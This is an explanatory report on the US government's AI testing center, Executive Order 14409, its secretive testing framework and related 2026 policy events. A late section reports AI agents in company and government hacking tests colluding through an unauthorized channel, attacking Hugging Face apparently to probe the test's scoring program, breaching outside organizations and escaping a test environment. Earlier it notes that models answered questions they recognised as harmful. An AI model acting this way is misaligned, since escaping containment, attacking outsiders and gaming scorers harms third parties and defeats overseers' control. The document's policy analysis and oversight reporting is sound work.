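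Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67%. More troublingly, models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and then answered it anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale also hoped to learn how much "uplift" a novice could get from a model, meaning help beyond what the person already knows. The scores are only indirect evidence of this. A novice who follows a half-correct procedure may fail, and a novice gains little from a correct one they could have found in a textbook. A direct measurement would compare people who have a model with people who don't, as the institute had suggested in its 2024 report on Sonnet.

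Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government needs its own tests because models adapt to tests that are widely distributed. He offered to repeat the exercise in any subject the government wanted, but said that officials must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. This division of labour is attractive for a small office. But the center already depends on companies for access, and it could come to rely on another company to write the questions. Twenty months is also a long time to wait for a benchmark in this field, though the next one may well come faster.

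NIST also lists a similar research agreement between the center and the non-profit OpenMined. The center has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to support tests of AI systems that agencies might buy, according to NIST.

### Why the public learned more about Chinese models

The center did publish figures on American models, but it used them for comparison with Chinese ones. Its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 show that the best American models were much better at attacking software than any Chinese model it had tested. The public had to rely on OpenAI and Anthropic to learn what the center had found wrong with ChatGPT Agent or Claude, and whether anyone had fixed it.

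Confidentiality explains part of this difference. Publishing a working attack before the developer has repaired the flaw would help criminals, and testers who have seen a company's safeguard designs aren't free to publish them. But OpenAI had repaired the ChatGPT Agent flaws within a day and described them publicly on September 12, so NIST could safely have included at least that much in its own notice 13 days later. In 2024, under the original agreements, the institute also published detailed results on Sonnet and o1, including an unflattering account of Sonnet's safeguards. Outsiders can't tell whether the terms had changed since then or the center had lost interest in such reports.

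The center's instructions probably explain more, because the White House's Action Plan requested published evaluations only of Chinese models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the current description of the center's work, assigns it to assess the capabilities of both "U.S. and adversary" systems, but mentions security vulnerabilities and foreign influence only for adversaries' systems. These instructions don't forbid a public report on an American model's weaknesses, but a manager deciding which report to finish first would have reason to choose the one the White House had requested.

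The center has another reason for caution because it needs companies to give it access. If it published a damaging report on Anthropic's classifiers, Anthropic could offer less time or fewer documents for the next test. DeepSeek has no such leverage, because the center can download its models without DeepSeek's cooperation. No public evidence shows that any company has threatened to withdraw, and both companies praised the center's work, but the center could recognize the risk without an explicit threat.

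Access to models cannot be the whole explanation. Anyone can download gpt-oss, an American model, so the center could have tested it and published a critical report without OpenAI's permission. The center used gpt-oss for comparison in its reports on Chinese models but does not appear to have published a separate assessment of it. This suggests that the center's priorities mattered more than access, although it may also have been reluctant to annoy OpenAI, whose next closed model it wanted to test.

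When companies publish the test results, they decide how much detail to give, and even a truthful company will more readily describe a weakness it has fixed than one it can't fix. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* sets out what a frontier assessment should disclose, including the methods, the resources available to testers and the checks on the results. But OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT Agent test leaves out the number of attempts and the time the testers spent. The center's 21-page report on GLM-5.2 gives the computing hardware, the limits on the agent tests and margins of error for nearly all the capability scores.

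## The May 2026 agreements and the June 2026 executive order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not offer to the public. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Bloomberg's *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Some of the flaws had gone unnoticed for decades. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations the model so that they could repair their software first. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts the first group at 20 organizations and the later one at 150.

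Attackers value flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about, because no fix exists yet. Skilled people find such flaws slowly, while a model can search many programs at once. Mythos could also combine several flaws into one attack. For example, one might let a malicious web page run code inside a browser, and another might let that code escape into the rest of the computer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss the model, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*.

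Anthropic was describing its own product, but Mythos's large lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, in the center's July assessment, pointed the same way.

Anthropic's caution could provide only a short delay. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), and Chinese developers were trying to catch up. The White House was now considering an order that would give the government a formal role in vetting all new models. It was also writing guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's new models, although the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" two months earlier.

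On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models might go through a process and reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, but nobody had that power over AI models as such. The White House dropped the idea almost at once. In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, Bailey (2026) counted 48 hours from the first report to the retreat.

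### Agreements with five companies

On May 5, the day before Hassett's remark, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A spokesperson said the two older partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported. The 2024 agreements therefore continued after the center's first renaming, but on different terms.

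The first agreements date from August 2024, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* states. Some later accounts date them to September 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST publicized their joint work.

The new agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, much like the access to "major new models" that NIST described in 2024. NIST disclosed more about the testing this time. It said that developers "frequently" give the center models with reduced or no safeguards, but it did not say who decides when to do so.

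The agreements also support testing in classified environments. A tester with a security clearance can compare a model's answer with classified information, such as a weapon design or a software flaw known only to an intelligence agency, but the public will probably never read the results. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that the center convenes. In 2024, NIST said the institute would work with UK AISI on its feedback to companies, but NIST's 2026 announcement does not mention UK AISI.

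NIST added that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. The number of models tested may be smaller, because a hacking test and a biology test of the same model might count as two evaluations. The total may also include assessments done after release, which NIST mentioned just before giving the number. By then the public had seen full government reports on the dangers of only two American models, the upgraded Sonnet and o1.

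NIST still did not specify a minimum testing period, who may publish results, or any consequence for a bad result. It does not appear to have published the text of any of the five agreements. Meta, which also develops frontier models, was not among the five companies.

### The order that Trump postponed

The White House showed companies a draft executive order late on Tuesday, May 19. The next day it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing on Thursday afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). President Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger the American lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he added (Insurance Journal, *Trump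 Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, reportedly called Trump that morning and argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing system. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing a Politico report, said that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also opposed the order and that OpenAI had supported it. These accounts of private conversations come largely from unnamed sources.

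The draft would not have forced the companies to do anything. Most of it told agencies to strengthen their own computer systems, and its section on frontier models already ruled out a licensing requirement. The main burden was a 90-day window for testing before release. Accounts differ on whether that was a minimum or a maximum. SiliconANGLE reported "at least 90 days", while Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) gave "up to 90 days". Fortune's version fits better with the "up to 30 days" in the final order.

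Frazier and Rozenshtein cited a count by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, which found that companies had released six models in a recent three-month period. If the models had arrived at regular intervals and each had undergone the full 90 days of testing, the government would have had about six to test at any one time. With a 30-day window, it would have had about two. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubted that the center had the resources to test about six at once.

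They still thought abandoning the order would be a mistake, because officials would keep asking for early access, but privately and on terms settled case by case. A serious attack might then push the White House to write harsher rules in a hurry. Trump also faced pressure from his own supporters. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies of his movement had urged him to make testing of advanced models mandatory.

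Trump signed the order on June 2, less than two weeks after postponing it. According to CSIS, the text was largely the same as a leaked draft, except that the window had been cut from 90 days to 30. Sacks now called the shorter window "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying a release, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a LessWrong essay that collects many of the reactions. His claim is plausible for a company that still has a month of its own safety tests to run, but a company that is ready to launch would have to wait.

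### What Order 14409 requires

Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to protect government networks and to help hospitals, banks and utilities obtain security tools, sometimes including the most capable models. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

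Section 3, on access to new models, gives three officials 60 days, until August 1, to set up the system: the treasury secretary, the secretary of war acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), and the secretary of homeland security acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Secretary of war" is the title the administration now prefers for the defence secretary.

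Under Section 3(a), these officials must "develop and maintain" a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number or public definition for it. Officials are to share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see them.

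The threshold concerns only hacking. A model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the system. The center's own agreements are not limited to hacking, and its earlier tests included biology.

The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording is loose, because the nearest earlier use of "determine" refers to the threshold, not to a decision about a particular model. But Section 3(b) lets a developer ask the government whether its model qualifies, and the order names nobody else to answer. The most natural reading is that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it.

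Sacks said that the order should apply only to a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to a small update such as the one from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. Officials may apply it that way, but the text does not mention step changes. If the NSA set the threshold at the level of Mythos and left it there, a small update to any model already above it would count as covered, and within a year or two most new frontier models might too. Officials can raise the threshold under their duty to "maintain" the benchmark, but nothing requires them to.

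Section 3(b) requires officials to design a voluntary framework together with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model under development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property. It can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. A bank, for example, could use the model to find security flaws in its payment system before criminals had an equally capable one. The order sets no criteria for choosing partners.

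Under the disclaimer in Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Sacks overstated this when he said that the order "expressly forbids" such a regime. The clause only prevents Section 3 from being read as a source of licensing power. It does not take away powers that agencies have under other laws, and Section 5 expressly preserves those powers.

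Under Section 5, the order is also subject to available funds and creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer that thought the NSA had misclassified its model could complain, but it could not sue on the basis of the order. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing appropriations and leaves unclear what resources agencies will have for the benchmark.

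### Which release the 30 days precede

Under the order, developers may give the government access to models for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The Congressional Research Service and CSIS both report this correctly. Fortune (2026) instead reported on the day of the signing that the government would vet models for up to a month "before their public release". Forlini (2026) described the window in the same way two months later in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

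The public launch can come later than the release to partners, and the order sets no interval between the two. A company could give its model to a group of banks one day and to the public the next day or six months later. Reports on the May draft counted the draft's 90 days from public release, which may explain the confusion.

The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner and gets the model first. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* raised the concern that, during those 30 days, a company might have to withhold its model from UK AISI, the independent evaluator METR, and security teams at companies such as Google. The order doesn't forbid such sharing, but a developer that wanted to stay on good terms with officials might avoid it.

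### What the order leaves the center

Order 14409 does not mention the center. It mentions NIST once, in the opening sentence of Section 3, which requires the three lead officials to consult several others, including the secretary of commerce "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology". Lutnick must therefore be consulted on the benchmark and the framework, and NIST's director speaks for him. The director could ask the center's staff for advice or offer their help with testing, but the order does not require either.

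The NSA had taken some of the center's influence over AI testing. Under President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, the NSA did classified cyber testing alongside the institute's unclassified work. Under Trump's order, which models get special treatment depends on the classified cyber test.

The order did not cancel the center's agreements or withdraw Lutnick's description of it as the industry's main point of contact. The center could keep testing models under its five MoUs, including for biological risks, which the order does not cover. CSIS expected little practical change for companies and saw the order as extending their existing cooperation to more agencies. The change was larger for the center. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials also told the center to pause public reports on its reviews while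 agencies carried out the order.

### One model, day by day

Suppose an American developer has nearly finished a model that is very good at breaking into computers. The 30-day limit is the only number in this example that comes from the order, and the dates are invented.

| Day | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer asks the government whether its model is covered | Voluntary for the developer |
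| 15 | The NSA director finds that the model meets the threshold | The government, with no deadline |
| 20 | The developer gives agencies access to the model | Voluntary for the developer |
| 20–49 | Agencies test the model | The developer can offer fewer than 30 days |
| 35 | The developer and officials choose a bank and a power company as trusted partners | Voluntary for the developer, with no deadline for officials |
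| 50 | The partners receive the model | The developer |
| 80 | The public receives the model | The developer |

In this example, the government sees the model 60 days before the public does. If the 30 days came before the public launch, as Fortune wrote, agencies would get the model on day 50, at the same time as the bank and the power company. The agencies could not then warn the developer about a dangerous ability before any outside company had access.

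The order does not say what should happen if, for example, testers discover on day 40 that the model can take over the controls of a water treatment plant. The agencies can tell the developer and ask for a delay. The developer can strengthen its safeguards, limit the model to a few partners or keep to its schedule, and none of these choices would violate the order.

Delays by the government could be more awkward, as Chilson noted that officials have no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for commenting on partners. If a developer asked on day 1 whether its model was covered and the NSA took until day 60 to answer, the developer would have to choose between launching late and launching a model that the government might then declare covered. Chilson feared that officials could use the lack of deadlines to favor some developers over others. He conceded that the informal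 arrangements before the order were open to the same abuse, so the order might still be an improvement.

The developer could also have skipped the first step. The Congressional Research Service warned that the system would have gaps if major developers declined to take part. If the developer had a separate MoU with the center and offered the same model under it, the center could have tested the model from day 1.

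Some critics don't believe a company could really refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and its main evidence is two events from June. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, a separate legal power, against two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said it had done so at the government's request. The broad release followed on July 9.

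OpenAI had planned an open launch, so the request changed its behaviour. But neither case relied on Section 3, since officials had not yet finished the framework. The threat came from other laws and would have existed even if Trump had never signed the order. The administration was also talking to companies that had not been treated this way. According to Forlini, Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

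### The framework of August 2026

On Monday, August 3, the White House said it had completed the framework by the August 1 deadline. It did not release the text, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But the companies had not yet seen the final details, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

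Officials briefed companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions, who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework at all and that the meetings had also covered open-source models. Open models are a hard case for any review before release, because a developer cannot recall a model's parameters once they are published, even if a partner later finds a problem.

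The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. Axios quoted a White House official who seemed to accept this distinction but said that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The order does not require publication, so the White House broke no rule. CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unreleased. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unpublished on October 13, and no later release appears to be on record.

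Confidentiality is easy to defend for parts of the framework. Describing how agencies protect an unreleased model might help someone steal it. But a criminal would seem to gain little from learning how a developer applies for a review, how quickly officials must answer, or what qualifies a company as a trusted partner.

Secrecy disadvantages companies that officials have not briefed. A small developer that expects its next model to be very good at hacking needs to know whether to leave a month for testing. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing could find it complicated to decide whether to take part. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, critics told Nolan (2026) that Washington might be deciding which companies get a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn the criteria,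 the partners or even which companies officials had invited.

The secrecy also makes it hard to check how voluntary the framework is. Its text might give companies an answer within a week and a right to withdraw, or tie participation to something they want from the government. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country "can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Foreign governments couldn't check the terms either, and Conner listed among his open questions whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with them.

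### The dispute over the classified benchmark

Officials have a good case for keeping the test questions secret. If developers can read them, the answers may end up in training data and inflate the scores. An NSA benchmark could also include unpatched security flaws, which would make the test realistic but dangerous to publish. Even *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, which criticizes the order's secrecy, accepts that officials may need to hide the contents of a test.

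The case for hiding the threshold and the results is weaker. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, pointed out that most researchers at AI companies have no security clearance. If the threshold is classified, they may not know whether the model they are training will need a review. He also asked what intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. The agencies could at least find flaws for the developer to fix, as the center did with ChatGPT Agent, but the order does not require them to report what they find.

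Keeping the threshold secret adds little protection under a voluntary scheme, because a developer that wants to avoid the review can choose not to ask for one. If the review were compulsory, it would be a serious worry that a published threshold might tempt a developer to keep its model just below it.

Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, was glad of the order but proposed a different design. The NSA would build a private benchmark and a portal where anyone could submit a model and get a score. The center would do most of the testing, and the intelligence agencies could add a confidential annex to its reports. He noted that companies already publish results on biological and cyber risks without revealing the questions. The center also publishes PortBench results without revealing the questions.

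Hammond also worried about trust abroad. A European hospital might hesitate to buy a model that an American spy agency had examined first. The concern goes beyond image, because the NSA breaks into foreign systems as well as defending American ones. It might learn of a new method of attack from a developer's model and keep it for its own use. Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, so the agencies testing these models were also eager customers. But the NSA probably knows more about sophisticated hacking than any civilian office, and a test made without its help would become outdated more easily.

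In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026, Mingyan Liu focused on the NSA director's role, arguing that the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they are all inside the government, and the director need not follow their advice.

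Many public bodies both write a rule and apply it. A city, for example, sets speed limits and fines drivers who break them, but drivers can see the limit and challenge the camera's reading in court. Under Order 14409, a developer may not know the threshold and has no right to contest the test result. Having one body set the threshold and apply it would be much less troubling if the threshold were public or if someone else could repeat the test.

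Liu proposed that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, while government agencies kept the final decision. Liu also proposed that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. The research centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they depend for money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, rather than on AI developers. They could catch a technical error in the benchmark, but they might be slower to tell their main customer that it had set the threshold at the wrong level.

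## Secrecy, vacant leadership and a second renaming, June to December 2026

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed Order 14409, Amrith Ramkumar reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. His article, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relied on unnamed sources. According to Gizmodo's account, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center would keep testing models and working with other agencies during the pause.

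The officials were reportedly worried that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. That is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a weaker one to withhold scores, which made up most of what the center had published.

Rivalry inside the administration may also have played a part. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that many agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the pause.

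In May, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and did not explain why.

### What the center published after the reported halt

The accounts of the halt conflict, and the order of events helps to show where.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause |
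| June 16 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| June 26 | Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let the center publish |
| July 17 | The center publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2 |
| July 23 | The center and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
| August 12 | They update the Kimi K3 assessment |
| August 13 | Representative Ro Khanna asks why findings on Chinese propaganda have stopped |
| November 8 | The Associated Press reports that the center has stopped publishing its research |

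The reported pause can't have covered all of the center's work, because the center did its whole assessment of GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released the model, a week after the Journal's article. Staff finished the assessment on July 8, and the center released it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). Nine days would have been enough for the White House to approve the text, but ordinary editing could take as long.

The report also included new hacking scores for American models, so any effort by officials to hide how well those models could hack was incomplete. According to NIST, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, Mythos Preview 65.6% and GLM-5.2 39.3%.

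Senator Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, understood the instruction as general. He wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, about reports that the center had to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His office then issued a press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), on June 30.

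In his August letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, complained mainly that the center had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. One of his questions also mentioned the wider block on assessment reports. The GLM-5.2 report supports his complaint, because it covers capabilities, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking, though the testers could run only a limited set of tests on that model.

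This omission is odd because the White House's Action Plan had asked the center to publish this kind of finding where appropriate. Officials may have changed their minds, or the center may have dropped the subject to save time. Khanna asked Lutnick to reply by September 1, but no reply appears to be public.

The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* makes a broader claim, that the center "has stopped publishing its research". It also dates the first questions from Congress to August and describes them as questions about reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. But Budd had asked in June, and Khanna's letter was mostly about Chinese propaganda.

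The Associated Press's claim fits the autumn much better than the summer. No model assessment appears to have followed the one of Kimi K3, and in late November the GLM-5.2 report was still the item under "News and Updates" on the center's NIST page. The center had not stopped publishing entirely, since it helped write public guidance in October.

The most plausible explanation is that officials held back reports on American models, or wanted to approve each report, and allowed the release of some work on Chinese models. The effect on reports about American models is hard to measure because the center had not published a full report on the dangers of an American model since December 2024. It may have had such a report ready in June, but outsiders cannot tell.

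Two people familiar with the center's role told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as before. The secrecy therefore mainly affected people outside the administration, including members of Congress. On August 4, Senator Mark Warner's office announced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) that he and four other Senate Democrats had asked the administration to explain its "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatened national security.

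### Three heads between April and July

The center also had trouble keeping a director. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic. The White House removed him four days into the job, according to Transformer, which linked the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

Chris Fall replaced him in late April. Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, according to the Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*. On July 20 the Commerce Department confirmed that Fall was resigning after three months.

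A Commerce official told Axios that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary and that Arvind Raman, the new director of NIST, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Khanna's letter instead cited public reporting that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. If the official is right about the search, it began before Fall's resignation became public. That timing would fit either account, so the reason for his departure remains unclear.

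Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had taken office at NIST on June 30. He became the center's acting director while continuing to run the agency. In July the department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks". The Associated Press found the post still vacant almost 16 weeks later, and there appears to be no record of an appointment since.

An acting director with another full-time job can sign a report or approve a test, but is in a weak position to argue with the White House. A vacancy may also discourage engineers from joining, because they can't know who will set the center's priorities in six months.

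### Money and staff compared with Britain

Congress gives the center $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million and the British budget at almost six times as much. Its figure for the center was higher because it included half of a $10 million loan that the center was spending over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for computer projects. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

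Transformer also reported that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff. If the ratios are right, Britain spends more per employee too. The extra money could pay for computing power or outside specialists, though part of the difference may come from how the two governments account for salaries and buildings.

The center had a small budget and a small team, which limited how many models it could test. But Transformer described its technical talent as among the strongest in Washington and named Paul Christiano, who still led its safety work.

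OpenAI had called for a stronger center in early June, days before the Journal's article. The company could benefit, because a well-staffed center might test its models faster and answer demands for stricter rules. Its request is still evidence against the idea that the leading developers wanted the center to fail.

### When the laboratories' own agents reached outside systems

While the center was changing directors, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their tests had broken into other organizations' computers. The best-documented case is the July 11 to 13 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. On July 20, the day Fall's resignation became public, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

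METR investigated independently and published its findings in August 2026. OpenAI had been running a test of hacking ability with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized channel, and about 700 agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

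On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organizations during incorrectly configured tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In an August 10 letter calling for open hearings, House Democrats noted that the two companies had announced these events themselves (Office of Representative Casar, 2026).

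No public account appears to credit the center with discovering, containing or investigating either company's incidents, though it may have helped in private. The testing agreements were poorly suited to such incidents, because NIST's announcements describe access to models and joint research but do not mention access to a company's internal test systems or a duty to report accidents.

If the center had tested the same OpenAI model in June, its staff might have learned that the model was very good at breaking into computers. But they would have run it in their own environment, so they would not have discovered the hole in OpenAI's isolated environment.

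A test of hacking ability also doesn't show whether an agent would attack without being told to, because the tester has told it to break in. The danger at Hugging Face came from agents attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent tests, told the Associated Press that checking the final result can miss a serious mistake along the way. For example, a tester may see only that an agent booked the right flight, not how it did so.

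A low hacking score doesn't guarantee that a model will stay contained, because containment also depends on how secure the test environment is. In the joint assessment, Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. The most capable models did so in 20 on average, according to NIST. Weeks later, according to Khanna's letter, a researcher reported that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment and reached the open internet.

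Government testers face the same hazard. UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. More money and staff had not prevented this. If the center grows and runs more realistic tests, it will need to take the same risk seriously.

The voluntary framework under Order 14409 came "weeks after rogue agents breached companies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a review timed to a model's release to partners could easily have come too late.

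### The White House accord of September 29

On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing".

The signatories promised to work with independent auditors, who would check whether AI systems worked as their designers intended. They also said they would try to ensure that their tools did not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The second promise directly addressed the summer's incidents. The accord also covered internal tests and oversight by company boards.

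These promises resemble the commitments of July 2023, when companies agreed to outside testing but faced no penalty for failing to arrange it. The Associated Press reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the new promises. Private auditors also depend on the companies, which can limit what the auditors see or stop using them.

The accord made the center's job less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked what role government testing had if companies were also building internal evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that the center can draw on classified knowledge that private auditors lack, and it doesn't depend on developers' fees. But public descriptions of the accord do not give the center the task of checking the auditors' work.

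### From AI to SI

The center's second renaming followed an executive order in late September. Trump told agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and "AI" with "SI", in their official communications and other non-statutory documents. The order's stated reason was that current systems had moved beyond imitating or automating human intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

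The order gave "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as AI has in federal law, so the term presumably covers even spam filters. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds people in many ways. Officials had 60 days, until late November, to develop a possible new definition.

NIST quickly adopted the term "super intelligence." By September 30 it had changed the title of its general AI page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*. By October 16 the center was publishing as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

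This renaming changed much less than the one in June 2025. The center's page still describes the functions Lutnick announced then, and the main difference is that "SI" has replaced "AI". The page still uses "Department of Defense", although the administration now prefers "Department of War", which suggests that someone replaced one term and left the rest of the text unchanged.

### A task force with 120 days

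On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group to coordinate federal work on AI and recommend a response to its risks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

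The Force's subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity and standards, which the center also works on. The Force is also responsible for reviewing how companies report breaches. Neither Lutnick nor Raman is among its named leaders, so the center must rely on others to bring its technical findings to the Force.

The Force's charter gives it 120 days to produce recommendations, though the administration may extend its work or move it elsewhere. The term would end on February 1, 2027, if counted from Trump's announcement. Such a short deadline may be useful when the technology is changing so fast, but it leaves little time to gather new evidence, which would be a good reason to use the center's existing tests.

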